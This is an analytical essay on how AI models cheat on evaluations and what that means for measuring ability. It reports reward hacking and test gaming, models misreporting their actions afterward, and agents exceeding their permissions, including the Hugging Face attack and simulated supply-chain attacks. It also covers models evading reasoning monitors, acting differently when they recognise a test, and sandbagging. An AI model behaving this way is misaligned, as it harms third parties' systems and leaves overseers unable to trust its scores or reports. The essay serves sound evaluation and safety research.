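Older AI systems often gamed specifications because they didn't know what their designers wanted. The boat-racing agent had no general knowledge of races, so it couldn't have known that OpenAI didn't want it to go round in circles. METR contrasts it with current language models, which can describe what their designers want and explain why cheating would be wrong.

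In 2025, METR tested this with OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In one task, o3 was supposed to write fast code for a graphics chip, but it planned to return an answer that the grader had already computed. METR asked it ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. At the usual 95% confidence level, that rules out a rate of "no" below about 74% for this plan. On some other tasks, however, o3 reliably answered that its shortcut matched what the user wanted.

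METR concludes that misunderstanding users is not why models cheat. The ten answers support that conclusion for one task, but the tasks on which o3 defended its shortcut fit a misunderstanding at least as well. METR itself suggests that models might treat its tests as games in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge, especially if the task already involves hacking.

Another weakness of asking the model afterwards is that the question prompts it to look at its plan again, and it may notice a problem that played no part in its earlier reasoning. What it wrote before acting is better evidence. METR built a classifier to find reasoning about cheating in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. OpenAI ran the classifier on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3 and shared the 15 highest-scoring cases, along with ten random ones. METR's reviewers confirmed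 that the high-scoring cases contained such reasoning. In those cases o3 didn't use the exploit by accident, though a model can plan to exploit a grader without thinking that the user would object.

*CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that does include that thought. Claude Opus 5 was asked to design a protein that would bind to a target, and was told that its manager would use the result to assess its abilities. After a checking tool rejected seven attempts, the model went looking for a colleague's designs. It wrote that using them would misrepresent what it could do and that it shouldn't look, then opened the file in its next action. This is about the strongest evidence a transcript can give that a model didn't misunderstand the task. But the seven rejections suggest that the model was struggling, so the case isn't evidence that it could have designed the protein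 itself.

One transcript doesn't show how common such awareness is. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI agents three machine-learning tasks, each containing a shortcut that raises the score on a public test set but is useless on a hidden one. Two AI judges classified the submitted solutions and, on average, called 57.1% reward hacking. For the runs on which both judges agreed, another AI judge looked for signs that the agent had recognised the problem, such as naming the shortcut or questioning the method. It found such signs in at least 88% of those runs for every agent except Kimi K2.5, which showed no awareness in 47.1% of its 34 runs.

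A model can recognise a shortcut without recognising that the user would object to it. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, often described the shortcut as a successful strategy. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found a similar attitude in different tasks. Models that showed their reasoning gave an explicit rationale for 72% of their exploits, typically treating the exploit as an efficient way to complete the task. The instructions in that study didn't mention cheating, so some of the models may have seen nothing wrong with the exploits.

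AISI's July 2026 study shows how little a model's own account can settle. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, AISI gave each of five models 475 runs on its hacking tasks. It published the rates of attempted cheating in charts, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the figures:

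| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

When AISI asked the models about these runs, they didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Even when they acknowledged an action, they often said it was permitted. AISI says this may be genuine misunderstanding. Alternatively, training may have taught the models to present their work favourably, or they may be bad at reporting what they did. The answers alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

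The models' chains of thought didn't answer the question either. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, because the model itself determines how much to write before each action. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases. In other runs, though, AISI saw models reason about whether an action would be cheating and then take it.

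An admission is more informative than a denial or silence because it shows that the model can at least apply the rule to its own case when prompted. But a pointed question might also lead a model that did nothing wrong to admit fault, so testers should ask the same question after honest runs. None of these responses shows whether the model could have done the work.

### Changing the instructions

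If models cheat because they have misunderstood the task, clearer instructions should stop them. METR tried this with o3 and had little success. In the experiment that Rogero reproduces, o3 hacked an optimisation task in 70% to 95% of runs, whichever request METR added to the instructions. When METR presented another version of the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still hacked it in 14 of 20 runs.

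METR ran each version 20 times and counted a run as hacking if the model's first response described a plan to hack. With so few runs, even the gap between 95% and 70% (19 runs against 14) could be due to chance. If the wording had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 9% of the time, according to an exact test. The experiment therefore can't show which wording works best, or that asking for the intended method increases hacking. But the model planned to hack in most runs despite plain requests, which is hard to explain by misunderstanding alone.

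A much larger experiment had a different result. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty tasks from Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles. The models had access to the web, where the solutions are available. Each model tried each task once with no instruction about cheating, once with a standard instruction and once with a severe one. The standard instruction told the model to exploit the actual vulnerability and not to look for the answer online or in the test's own infrastructure. The severe instruction listed prohibited actions in more detail, told the model that its run was being monitored and threatened automatic failure.

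An AI judge audited all 1,518 transcripts, a pattern-matching program checked for anything the judge missed, and a person resolved the remaining disagreements. The researchers excluded one model's results under the standard instruction because it usually stopped without doing anything.

| Average across models | No instruction | Standard instruction | Severe instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the model tried to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
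| Tasks passed without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

Among the 21 models with valid results in both conditions, the standard instruction reduced cheated passes from 75 to 30 and raised honest passes from 130 to 174. The total barely changed, from 205 to 204. So in many of the runs without an instruction, the models seem to have looked up answers to puzzles they could have solved themselves.

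The clearest case is Claude Opus 4.8. With no instruction, it passed 19 of the 23 tasks, but cheated on 11 of those 19. With the standard instruction, it passed 20, all honestly. At most 12 of those 20 were tasks it had earlier solved honestly (eight) or failed (four), so at least eight were tasks it had earlier passed by cheating. A scorer who marked all 11 cheated passes as failures would have credited the model with eight tasks when it could do at least 20.

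This is good evidence against inability, but it is less clear whether the models misunderstood the task. When given no instruction, they had a web search tool and no rule against using it to find solutions. Kouremetis and colleagues call this cheating, but a model could reasonably have taken it for permitted research. The number of tasks with web cheating fell from 161 to 76 under the standard instruction, as one would expect if many models hadn't known it was not allowed.

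The remaining cheating is harder to excuse. The standard instruction had already forbidden both kinds of cheating, yet attempts halved again when the wording became severe. The severe instruction listed more prohibited actions, which may explain part of that fall. But it also threatened a penalty, and a model that responds to a penalty may have understood the rule all along. The audit also found seven cases under the severe wording in which a model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

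A "clean" pass also doesn't prove that the model worked out the solution from scratch. The puzzles come from public competitions held between 2022 and 2024, so a model might remember a published solution from its training, and an audit of its actions wouldn't catch that. Each model had only one try at each task under each instruction. When a model didn't cheat on a task under either of two instructions, its result still differed between them 18.9% of the time, and Kouremetis and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from differences of four tasks or fewer for a single model.

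Under the severe instruction, Opus 4.8's honest passes fell from 20 to 14, a drop larger than that margin. This may be chance, since one large swing among 22 models isn't surprising. But a threat of failure could also deter a model from legitimate steps that look like prohibited ones, as CAISI warned overly restrictive rules could. Kouremetis and colleagues say the instructions have no measurable downside, which is true of average honest passes but may not be true of every model.

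Instructions had much less effect in BaitBench. A rule warning against the relevant kinds of shortcut reduced reward hacking from 60.2% to 54.0% of runs. Most of the change came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24.4 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8.3 points. Prasad and colleagues also asked agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it. The reward hacking rate was 56.3% with this request and 55.6% without it.

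A rule against an action, such as searching for a solution, may be easier to obey than a rule against a statistical fault, because the agent has to work out whether its method has that fault. But the agents usually showed that they had noticed the problem, so failure to recognize it is unlikely to explain most of the hacking.

Phan and colleagues leave such prohibitions out of their main tests. They argue that someone assessing a job candidate shouldn't have to list every dishonest act, and that an explicit ban suggests somebody may be checking for that act. When they did add "Don't cheat!" or a request for the model's own work, cheating often fell substantially, but one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated more when they asked for its own work. In any such experiment, a fall in cheating after a warning doesn't prove that the model had misunderstood the task, because the warning also gives the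 model more reason to expect a check.

### Closing the shortcut

Testers can remove the shortcut and run the task again, so they don't have to rely on the model's obedience. The software company Cursor did this for SWE-bench Pro after its auditing model judged that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known fix in 63% of its successful runs. According to Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, the auditor saw the problem and the transcript but not whether the run had passed. When Cursor removed the project's history and blocked most internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

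The 63% is the proportion of passes in which the model retrieved the fix, while the 14.1 points are how far its score fell when it could no longer do so. If the model could solve a task without help, closing the shortcut did not lower its score on that task, even if it had copied the answer before.

The earlier algebra makes the difference precise. With *s* for the share of honest passes, *c* for the share of shortcut passes and *q* for the proportion of those that the model could have achieved honestly, its score falls from *s + c* to *s + qc* when the shortcut closes:

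(s + c) − (s + qc) = (1 − q)c

For Opus 4.8, *c* is 63% of 87.1%, or about 54.9% of all tasks, which leaves 32.2% for *s*. If the model had been unable to solve any of the tasks on which it retrieved a fix, its score would have fallen to about 32%. It fell only to 73.0%, so *q* is about 0.74. By this estimate, the model could have solved roughly three quarters of those tasks itself.

That estimate assumes that the model's other results stayed the same. A more cautious calculation assumes that it kept all its honest passes and also solved every task it had previously failed (12.9%). Together these make up 45.1% of tasks, so at least 27.9% of all tasks must be ones it solved after previously retrieving the fix, which is still about half of the tasks on which it had done so. Both figures assume that the auditing model judged the runs correctly.

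A model's score can therefore fall only slightly even if it copied often. Suppose that one model takes a shortcut on 2% of tasks and could have done half of those without it, while another takes it on 50% and could have done 98% of those without it. Both scores fall by one point. In Cursor's test, Opus 4.6's score fell by less than a point. Jain may be right to conclude that reward hacking is far more common in newer models, but the size of the fall can't establish that without an audit of the older model's runs.

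Closing the shortcut also removed some legitimate help. Under Cursor's restrictions, a model could download software packages but could not read documentation online, as programmers normally can. This may explain part of the fall in the score, in which case the model's ability under ordinary working conditions was higher than the restricted score suggests. Jain acknowledges that access to the web or a project's history can be a proper part of some tests.

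Some of the remaining passes probably weren't genuine solutions either. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, so a score of 73.0% probably includes passes on broken tasks. Restricting a model's tools also can't remove fixes that it remembers from training.

Cursor had some commercial interest in the results, since it sells a coding model, Composer 2.5. But Composer lost more than any other model in the study, falling from 74.7% to 54.0%. This 20.7-point drop shows only that it lost more credit than Opus 4.8. Cursor didn't report an audited share of copied fixes for Composer, so there is no way to estimate how often it took a shortcut on a task it could have done.

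Scores on other tests can also show that a gain came from a shortcut. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a training run in which the model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, with no similar rise on other benchmarks. The model had found reference solutions left in the test environment. A real improvement in coding should have raised its other scores too, so the jump was poor evidence of new skill. However, the comparison doesn't show which of the copied tasks the model could have solved without copying.

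Thaman ran a more controlled experiment on 13 models, the newest from 2025. The tasks have several steps, such as cleaning data or finding the cause of a fault in a log, and each can be completed honestly. The grader recomputes the correct result outside the model's environment. It records correctness and exploits separately, so a run can be both correct and dishonest.

Thaman then hardened the environment by restricting access to files, checking individual steps and protecting the grading process. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly moved, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Whether this shows that the models could do without the exploits depends on whether the runs with exploits had been correct. If all of them had, then 76.7% of runs were both correct and honest before the change, compared with at least 82.0% afterwards, so the models would have replaced most of the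 exploits with honest work. If none of them had, blocking the exploits could not have lowered the success rate, so the steady rate doesn't show whether the models could do those tasks honestly.

In one task, o3 had to find certain entries in a large log, which normally took about eight steps. It found a file containing the answers and copied them in two steps. When Thaman removed the file, o3 solved the task as intended, so inability doesn't explain the shortcut. But no rule forbade using the file, so the case doesn't show whether o3 knew it wasn't supposed to.

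Some exploits may be a response to difficulty. Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks without adding new loopholes, and the median number of steps in an honest solution rose from 12 to 23. All 13 models exploited the harder versions more often. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though a change that small in a single model could be due to chance. In BaitBench, too, reward hacking fell from 70.7% of runs with the smallest data sets to 47.9% with the largest. Prasad and colleagues think this is because larger data sets make the honest pattern easier to find, but the trend didn't hold for one of their three tasks.

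Comparisons between models, however, suggest that inability is not the main cause of cheating. If it were, weaker models should cheat more, but neither AISI nor Kouremetis and colleagues found a clear relationship between a model's ability and its rate of cheating. These comparisons are rough, because models also differ in their training and a weak model may be unable to find the shortcut. The evidence fits a middle position in which a model can often do the task as intended, but becomes more likely to take a shortcut as the honest work gets longer or less certain to succeed. Whether a model could have done the task then depends on how much time and how many attempts the tester allows.

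BaitBench's hidden test sets also close a shortcut, but only after the agent has finished its solution. Among regression tasks, which require predicting a number, the median increase in error on the hidden data was 1.005 for solutions that the judges called reward hacking and 0.012 for the others. The hacked solutions hadn't captured the pattern that the task was about. An agent that submitted a bad solution might still have been able to build a good one, but finding out would require another run without the shortcut.

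### Removing the honest route

Testers can also leave only dishonest ways to pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench (a set of shorter programming problems), so that they contradicted the written task. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong result, and in the "conflicting" version, two tests require incompatible results. The instructions tell the model to put the written task first, so any pass means that the model broke them, and testers don't have to judge its motives.

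The design detects shortcuts well, but it doesn't provide the information about ability that closing a shortcut does. No model can pass these tests honestly, so *q* is zero by construction. A pass doesn't show whether the model could have solved the original problem, and a fail may be the correct result.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Misunderstanding could explain some of the difference between the two SWE-bench versions. Two tests that contradict each other are obviously broken, but a single wrong expectation in a large project might look like a detail missing from the description. The instructions specified whether the description or the test should take priority, but a model would still have to detect the conflict.

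The wording of the instructions mattered a great deal for the shorter problems. Zhong and colleagues tried four instructions on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. The loosest was to follow the description and pass all the tests, which is impossible. The strictest was to stop and explain if the model found a faulty test. GPT-5's rate fell from 92% with the loosest to 1% with the strictest, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. Scores on the ordinary version of the benchmark didn't differ significantly between instructions, so the strict wording evidently didn't make the models worse at programming.

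The contradiction in the loosest instruction can't fully explain the cheating. Another version asked the models only to follow the description and leave the tests alone, and both still cheated more than 85% of the time. But the models could submit up to ten times and learned after each attempt which tests had failed. This feedback could have suggested that the goal was to pass the tests, whatever the instructions said. Across all models, allowing several submissions raised cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%.

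The strict instruction had much less effect on SWE-bench, where GPT-5's rate on the conflicting tasks fell only from 66% to 54%. This may be partly because Zhong and colleagues told the model to stop if a test was faulty but kept asking it to continue after a failed submission. When they let the model end the run by asking for a person to step in, GPT-5's rate dropped to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

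A model has to recognise that something is wrong with a task before it can sensibly use that exit, so GPT-5 could probably detect many of the contradictions it had previously worked around. This is evidence that it had not misunderstood the tasks. However, its earlier behaviour was not entirely a free choice, because it had no accepted way to finish. A model that barely uses the exit may have missed the fault, or it may have noticed it and carried on.

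Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a similar split in their three impossible settings. Telling models what to do if they couldn't solve a task greatly reduced specification gaming by OpenAI's and xAI's models, but had no effect on the others or slightly increased it. The instruction worked best in a data-entry task where the file describing one job was empty. When told to skip any job they couldn't do, every model except Grok made up an answer less than 3% of the time, and Grok did so 7% of the time. The researchers accept that some of their settings may be ambiguous in ways they didn't notice, but point out that in most settings at least one model rarely gamed the task, which is some evidence that a model could work out what they wanted.

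Phan and colleagues object that an obviously impossible task can leave a model unsure what its user expects. A model might conclude that the test is broken, fix it and say so, which could be helpful in ordinary work. ImpossibleBench counts any pass as cheating, even if the model discloses what it did. This is a fair measure of rule-breaking when the model was told not to change the tests, but it would be an unfair measure of dishonesty.

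A less artificial way to make honest success impossible is to have a model play chess against an opponent it can't beat. Kouremetis and colleagues cite a study by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which some reasoning models hacked the game's software when they faced a stronger opponent. OpenAI's o3 did so in 88% of runs, while the older chat models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only when the researchers nudged them. A model that plays such a game fairly will lose, so the hacked games don't show how it would behave in a game it could win. They also don't show whether the model thought it was allowed to win by any means.

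Phan and colleagues found that this last possibility matters. In a later chess test, another researcher had asked models to beat the best current chess algorithms. When Phan and colleagues replaced that request with one to demonstrate their chess ability against other players, cheating fell sharply. A model could take the original request as an engineering problem in which outside help is welcome, whereas a request to show its own ability makes it much clearer that it should choose the moves itself.

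## How the purpose of the evaluation changes what counts

People run evaluations to help them decide something. A government institute may want to know whether a model is dangerous, a company whether to trust it with work, and a researcher whether models are improving. They can rightly draw different conclusions from the same transcript, because a mistake would have different consequences for each of them.

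Suppose a model has to speed up a database inside a closed test environment. In one run it breaks into a server outside that environment, finds a finished solution and submits it. The grader checks only the speed, so the run passes.

| Purpose | How to read the run | The more costly error |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether the model is dangerous | It can break into a server like that one, and sometimes does so unasked | Missing an ability or tendency that the model has |
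| Deciding whether to rely on it for work | A serious failure, because it skipped the work and attacked a system it had no business touching | Trusting a model that won't do the job properly |
| Tracking progress over time | A pass, a fail or an exclusion, so long as the same rule applies to every model | Using a rule that is further off for newer models than for older ones |

The standards of proof can be far apart. Suppose that taking precautions against a dangerous model means losing 1 unit, and that going without them means losing 100 if the model is dangerous. If the precautions work, they are worth taking once the probability of danger exceeds 1%. Now suppose that a company gains 1 unit from every job a model does properly and loses 9 from every job it botches. The company should use the model only if it does more than 90% of jobs properly. One impressive transcript may be enough to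 justify the precautions, but it is far too little evidence for the company to rely on the model.

OpenAI applied a precautionary standard to Astra, then an unreleased model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, which requires much less evidence than showing that the model had them. False alarms still do harm, because unneeded safeguards delay useful research and people stop acting on warnings that repeatedly prove false.

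Evaluators sometimes have to judge danger without a good measurement. METR had no robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because of cheating, but still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That seems reasonable, though some of the evidence came from the company whose model METR was judging.

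When an evaluation is used to track progress, an error that is the same for every model does little harm, because the difference between two models' scores is still correct. An error that varies between models distorts the comparison. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Sol's time horizon was roughly level with that of the older Claude Opus 4.6 when cheats counted as failures, and far ahead of it when they counted as successes. Whether the results show any progress therefore depends on the scoring rule. Test conditions can have a similar effect. AISI found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes how fast the most advanced models appear to improve.

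### A hacking test with a set-up error

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest hacking test, simulates a well-protected company network with no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. But a mistake in AISI's network setup let the two successful models skip part of the intended work, because they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

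Someone assessing danger should still count these results. A criminal who already had a foothold in a company's network would start from a similar position, and the models did everything after that point themselves. AISI says the results show the models' minimum capabilities, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

A company that wanted to use the model to test its own defences would need to know more. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which rules out success rates below about 78% on this network at the 95% confidence level. But the network had no human defenders or cloud services, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the results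 as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

The comparison between Sol and the Astra models is probably still a valid measure of progress despite the mistake, since Sol presumably had the same head start and failed anyway. A comparison with AISI's earlier and easier networks is less reliable. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will test starting positions inside and outside the network separately, which should show how much the mistake helped.

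### One run in fifty

Suppose a model breaks into an outside system, unasked, in one of 50 test runs. That run can change the model's average score by at most two points, so someone tracking progress can almost ignore it. But if the true rate is 2%, testers should expect 20 break-ins in 1,000 runs, and the chance of seeing none is 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than two in a billion.

The true rate may not be 2%. One break-in in 50 runs gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 10.6%, so 1,000 runs might produce no break-ins or more than 100.

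AISI had a similar result in July 2026, when it found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber-security evaluation. Only one of the 35 runs involving Sol contained any, which is compatible with a rate as high as 15%. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort by Anthropic's Mythos 5, so counting them as separate events would exaggerate how often such efforts begin. The rate also depends on the instructions. OpenAI notes that AISI gave the agents internet access without explicitly telling them how they could and couldn't use it.

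Even a low rate of misbehavior matters to anyone who relies on a model every day. OpenAI tested Sol on real coding tasks from its own employees, and in about one task in 400, the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. A team that gave it 50 such tasks a day would see this about once every eight days. Transformer mentions invented research results and sensitive data uploaded to unapproved services as examples. A team that checks all the model's work might accept that rate, but a hospital handling patient records probably wouldn't.

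AISI points out that the consequences of cheating could grow even if models cheat no more often, because a more capable model can do more damage each time. If the rate of cheating halves while the average damage per incident grows tenfold, the expected damage is five times as large.

### No event in 475 runs

In the July study in which AISI found that every model tried to cheat, it gave each model 475 runs. Imagine another model that completes 475 runs without a single break-in. The highest rate compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that gives a 5% chance of seeing no events:

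(1 − p)⁴⁷⁵ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.63%

The upper limit on the break-in rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs. At the limit here, there would be about six break-ins in 1,000 runs, or about 630 a day in a service that handled 100,000 jobs a day. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take roughly 30,000 clean runs. That may be more than a company needs for a model that tidies spreadsheets, but it isn't many for one that could damage a power grid.

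The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the ones that testers want to predict. But a model's behaviour can change a great deal with its prompt, software and safeguards. In one evaluation, OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise computer infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the harness and instructions it uses for ChatGPT, which would reduce a 2% rate to 0.02% or less. A clean record under ChatGPT's conditions therefore doesn't establish an upper limit on how often the same model would misbehave in an internal test without them.

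Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI systems typically know when they are being tested, can choose to behave better, and do. Suppose a model recognises 95% of tests and never breaks in when it does, but breaks in on 5% of other runs. Its rate in tests is then 0.25%, so it has about a 30% chance of completing 475 test runs without a break-in. If it does, the testers would report an upper limit of 0.63%, while the rate in real use might be eight times as high. More runs of the same test would eventually reveal a break-in, but the measured rate would still be far below 5%.

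### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in software to retrieve a hidden string. The agents were supposed to work without access to the internet or to one another. Some tasks had no honest solution because the weakness couldn't be exploited.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how many agents, usually ones with impossible tasks, began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared system, and about 700 of those joined an attack on the AI repository Hugging Face. The investigators found that agents knew the attack was outside their task but joined anyway because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating.

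METR found that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden strings, but they believed, from reading about the benchmark, that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the strings in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. The two accounts are partly compatible, since agents could have started by looking for answers and later tried to understand the scorer. OpenAI's grader didn't make the check that the agents were worried about, so breaking into Hugging Face didn't improve their scores.

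A reader who saw only those scores would have learned almost nothing about the incident. Before it, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. But in the attack, agents found and combined previously unknown weaknesses in real systems.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and concluded that its models are now powerful, persistent and collaborative enough to find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems if safeguards are insufficient. METR was more cautious about how much skill the agents' other projects had required. It judged that the group had reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, but said it was hard to know how difficult some of them were without further experiments. During the period METR examined,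 the agents never achieved their goal of finding a general way to fool the scorer.

These conclusions concern a group of agents with a great deal of computing time, so they don't transfer directly to one agent working alone. The 700 participants also aren't 700 independent observations of how readily a model attacks outsiders, because the agents read each other's messages and many joined an attack already under way. The incident is enough to show that such an attack is possible, but it should count as closer to a single event when estimating how often such attacks start.

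A company deciding whether to use one of these models for office work should therefore give the incident some weight, but not treat it as an estimate of how often the models would fail. The agents ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have, and some declined to take part. But the persistence that led agents to look for a way round an impossible task could also cause trouble at work, where people sometimes assign impossible tasks without realizing it.

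METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand long transcripts, though they describe those agents as often unreliable. They couldn't run the main model involved. Their account of what happened in the transcripts is therefore much better supported than any estimate of how often it would happen again.

### AISI's simulated attacks

AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra for similar behaviour in a simulation, where an attack could reach no real system. It looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people's programs depend on. Nobody had asked the model to attack those targets. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the share of runs in which each model completed such an attack:

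| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | None |

AISI had switched off the classifiers, the filters that normally block this kind of activity. It then tried clearer instructions that limited Astra to a list of local systems. The model still occasionally completed attacks, so a misunderstanding of the original wording can't explain all of them.

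Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. An employer might find Astra's requests mildly encouraging, since a "no" might have stopped the attack, but the test doesn't show whether Astra would have obeyed.

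Completing an attack takes both the willingness to try and the skill to finish, so the table can't be read as a trend in either one alone. A model that tried in every run and always failed would score zero. AISI also found that Astra engaged in unauthorised attack activity more often than the other two models, which suggests that greater skill at finishing isn't the whole explanation. The combined figure is useful for judging danger because harm requires both willingness and skill.

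AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. A model might restrain itself if it suspects a test, or act more freely if it concludes that nothing is real. The 29.2% could therefore be too low or too high as an estimate of behaviour elsewhere. AISI says only that Astra could attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

OpenAI's own test suggested the opposite. It drew on lessons from the Hugging Face incident and checked whether models went beyond the permitted targets when a task was difficult or impossible. When OpenAI released Astra, it reported that, without the safeguards it uses in its products, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. If there were only 20 cases, Astra's result would still be consistent with a true rate of 14%.

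Both results could be right, because the tests presented different situations. After the incident, OpenAI worked on training its models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible, which is close to what its test measured. AISI's simulation may have given Astra opportunities that this training didn't cover. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out the independent findings, though OpenAI described them in the system card.

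### When testers catch less cheating

In its report on Sol, METR warned against assuming that a new model is better behaved than the previous one just because testers catch it cheating less often. METR found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because the cheating suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also detect more serious misbehaviour. METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection.

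Chris Painter of METR has compared the problem to a student who stops being caught cheating. The teacher can't tell from the records whether the student has become honest or better at cheating.

The cheating rate that testers observe is the true rate multiplied by the share of cases they catch. If a model cheats in 10% of runs and testers catch 80% of those, they observe 8%. If they observe 2% for the next model, it may cheat in 2.5% of runs while testers still catch 80% of cases, or it may still cheat in 10% of runs while testers catch only 20%.

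One objection is that METR's argument makes every result look bad, since frequent cheating is a problem and rare cheating is suspicious. That would be a fair complaint if nothing could separate the explanations, but they lead to different predictions:

| Explanation for the fall | What testers should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| The model is less inclined to cheat | The rate stays low on unfamiliar tasks and in real use, and monitors still catch cheating that testers plant on purpose |
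| It hides its cheating better | Monitors miss more planted cases, or scores drop when testers close shortcuts that nobody had seen the model use |
| It recognises tests | The rate rises as tests become more realistic |
| Training removed only the familiar kinds of cheating | The rate falls on old tests but not on new ones |
| The tests have fewer loopholes or clearer rules | Older models cheat less on them too |
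| The model needs shortcuts less because it is more capable | Cheating returns when the tasks become hard for the new model |

More than one of these can be true at once. For example, the contrast between OpenAI's test and AISI's is consistent with training having removed familiar kinds of misbehaviour, but the tests differ in too many ways to establish this.

Testers can measure how good their monitors are by giving agents a hidden side task and seeing how often another model notices. METR has run such experiments and found that detection depends on how strong the agent is relative to the monitor. A monitor that worked well on last year's models may therefore catch less this year, even if the new models make no special effort to hide anything.

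OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade monitoring of their written reasoning, which is some evidence that concealment is possible. They did so mostly in tests that instructed them to, however, and evading a monitor on request doesn't show that a model does so habitually. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate restrictions. Written reasoning can also be ambiguous. Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 did, which could mean that it recognised tests less often or that it recognised them without mentioning it.

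Evidence from inside the company would help most. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved in an incident, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts and search the training data for similar episodes. METR also suggests removing parts of a model's training data to see how its behaviour changes. If training had taught a model to avoid getting caught, this experiment might show it, but an ordinary test before release probably wouldn't.

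### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Inferring from failure that a model can't do a task assumes that it was trying, which for Harding and Sharadin means that its output was directed at the task. If it wasn't, the failure may not be evidence of what the model can or can't do.

Suppose a model without some dangerous ability always fails a test for it, while a model that has the ability and tries fails 10% of the time. One failure then multiplies the odds that the model lacks the ability by 10, and a few more make the case overwhelming. Now let *u* be the probability that a model with the ability would fail every run on purpose. After *n* failures, the odds are multiplied by:

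1 / (u + (1 − u) × 0.1ⁿ)

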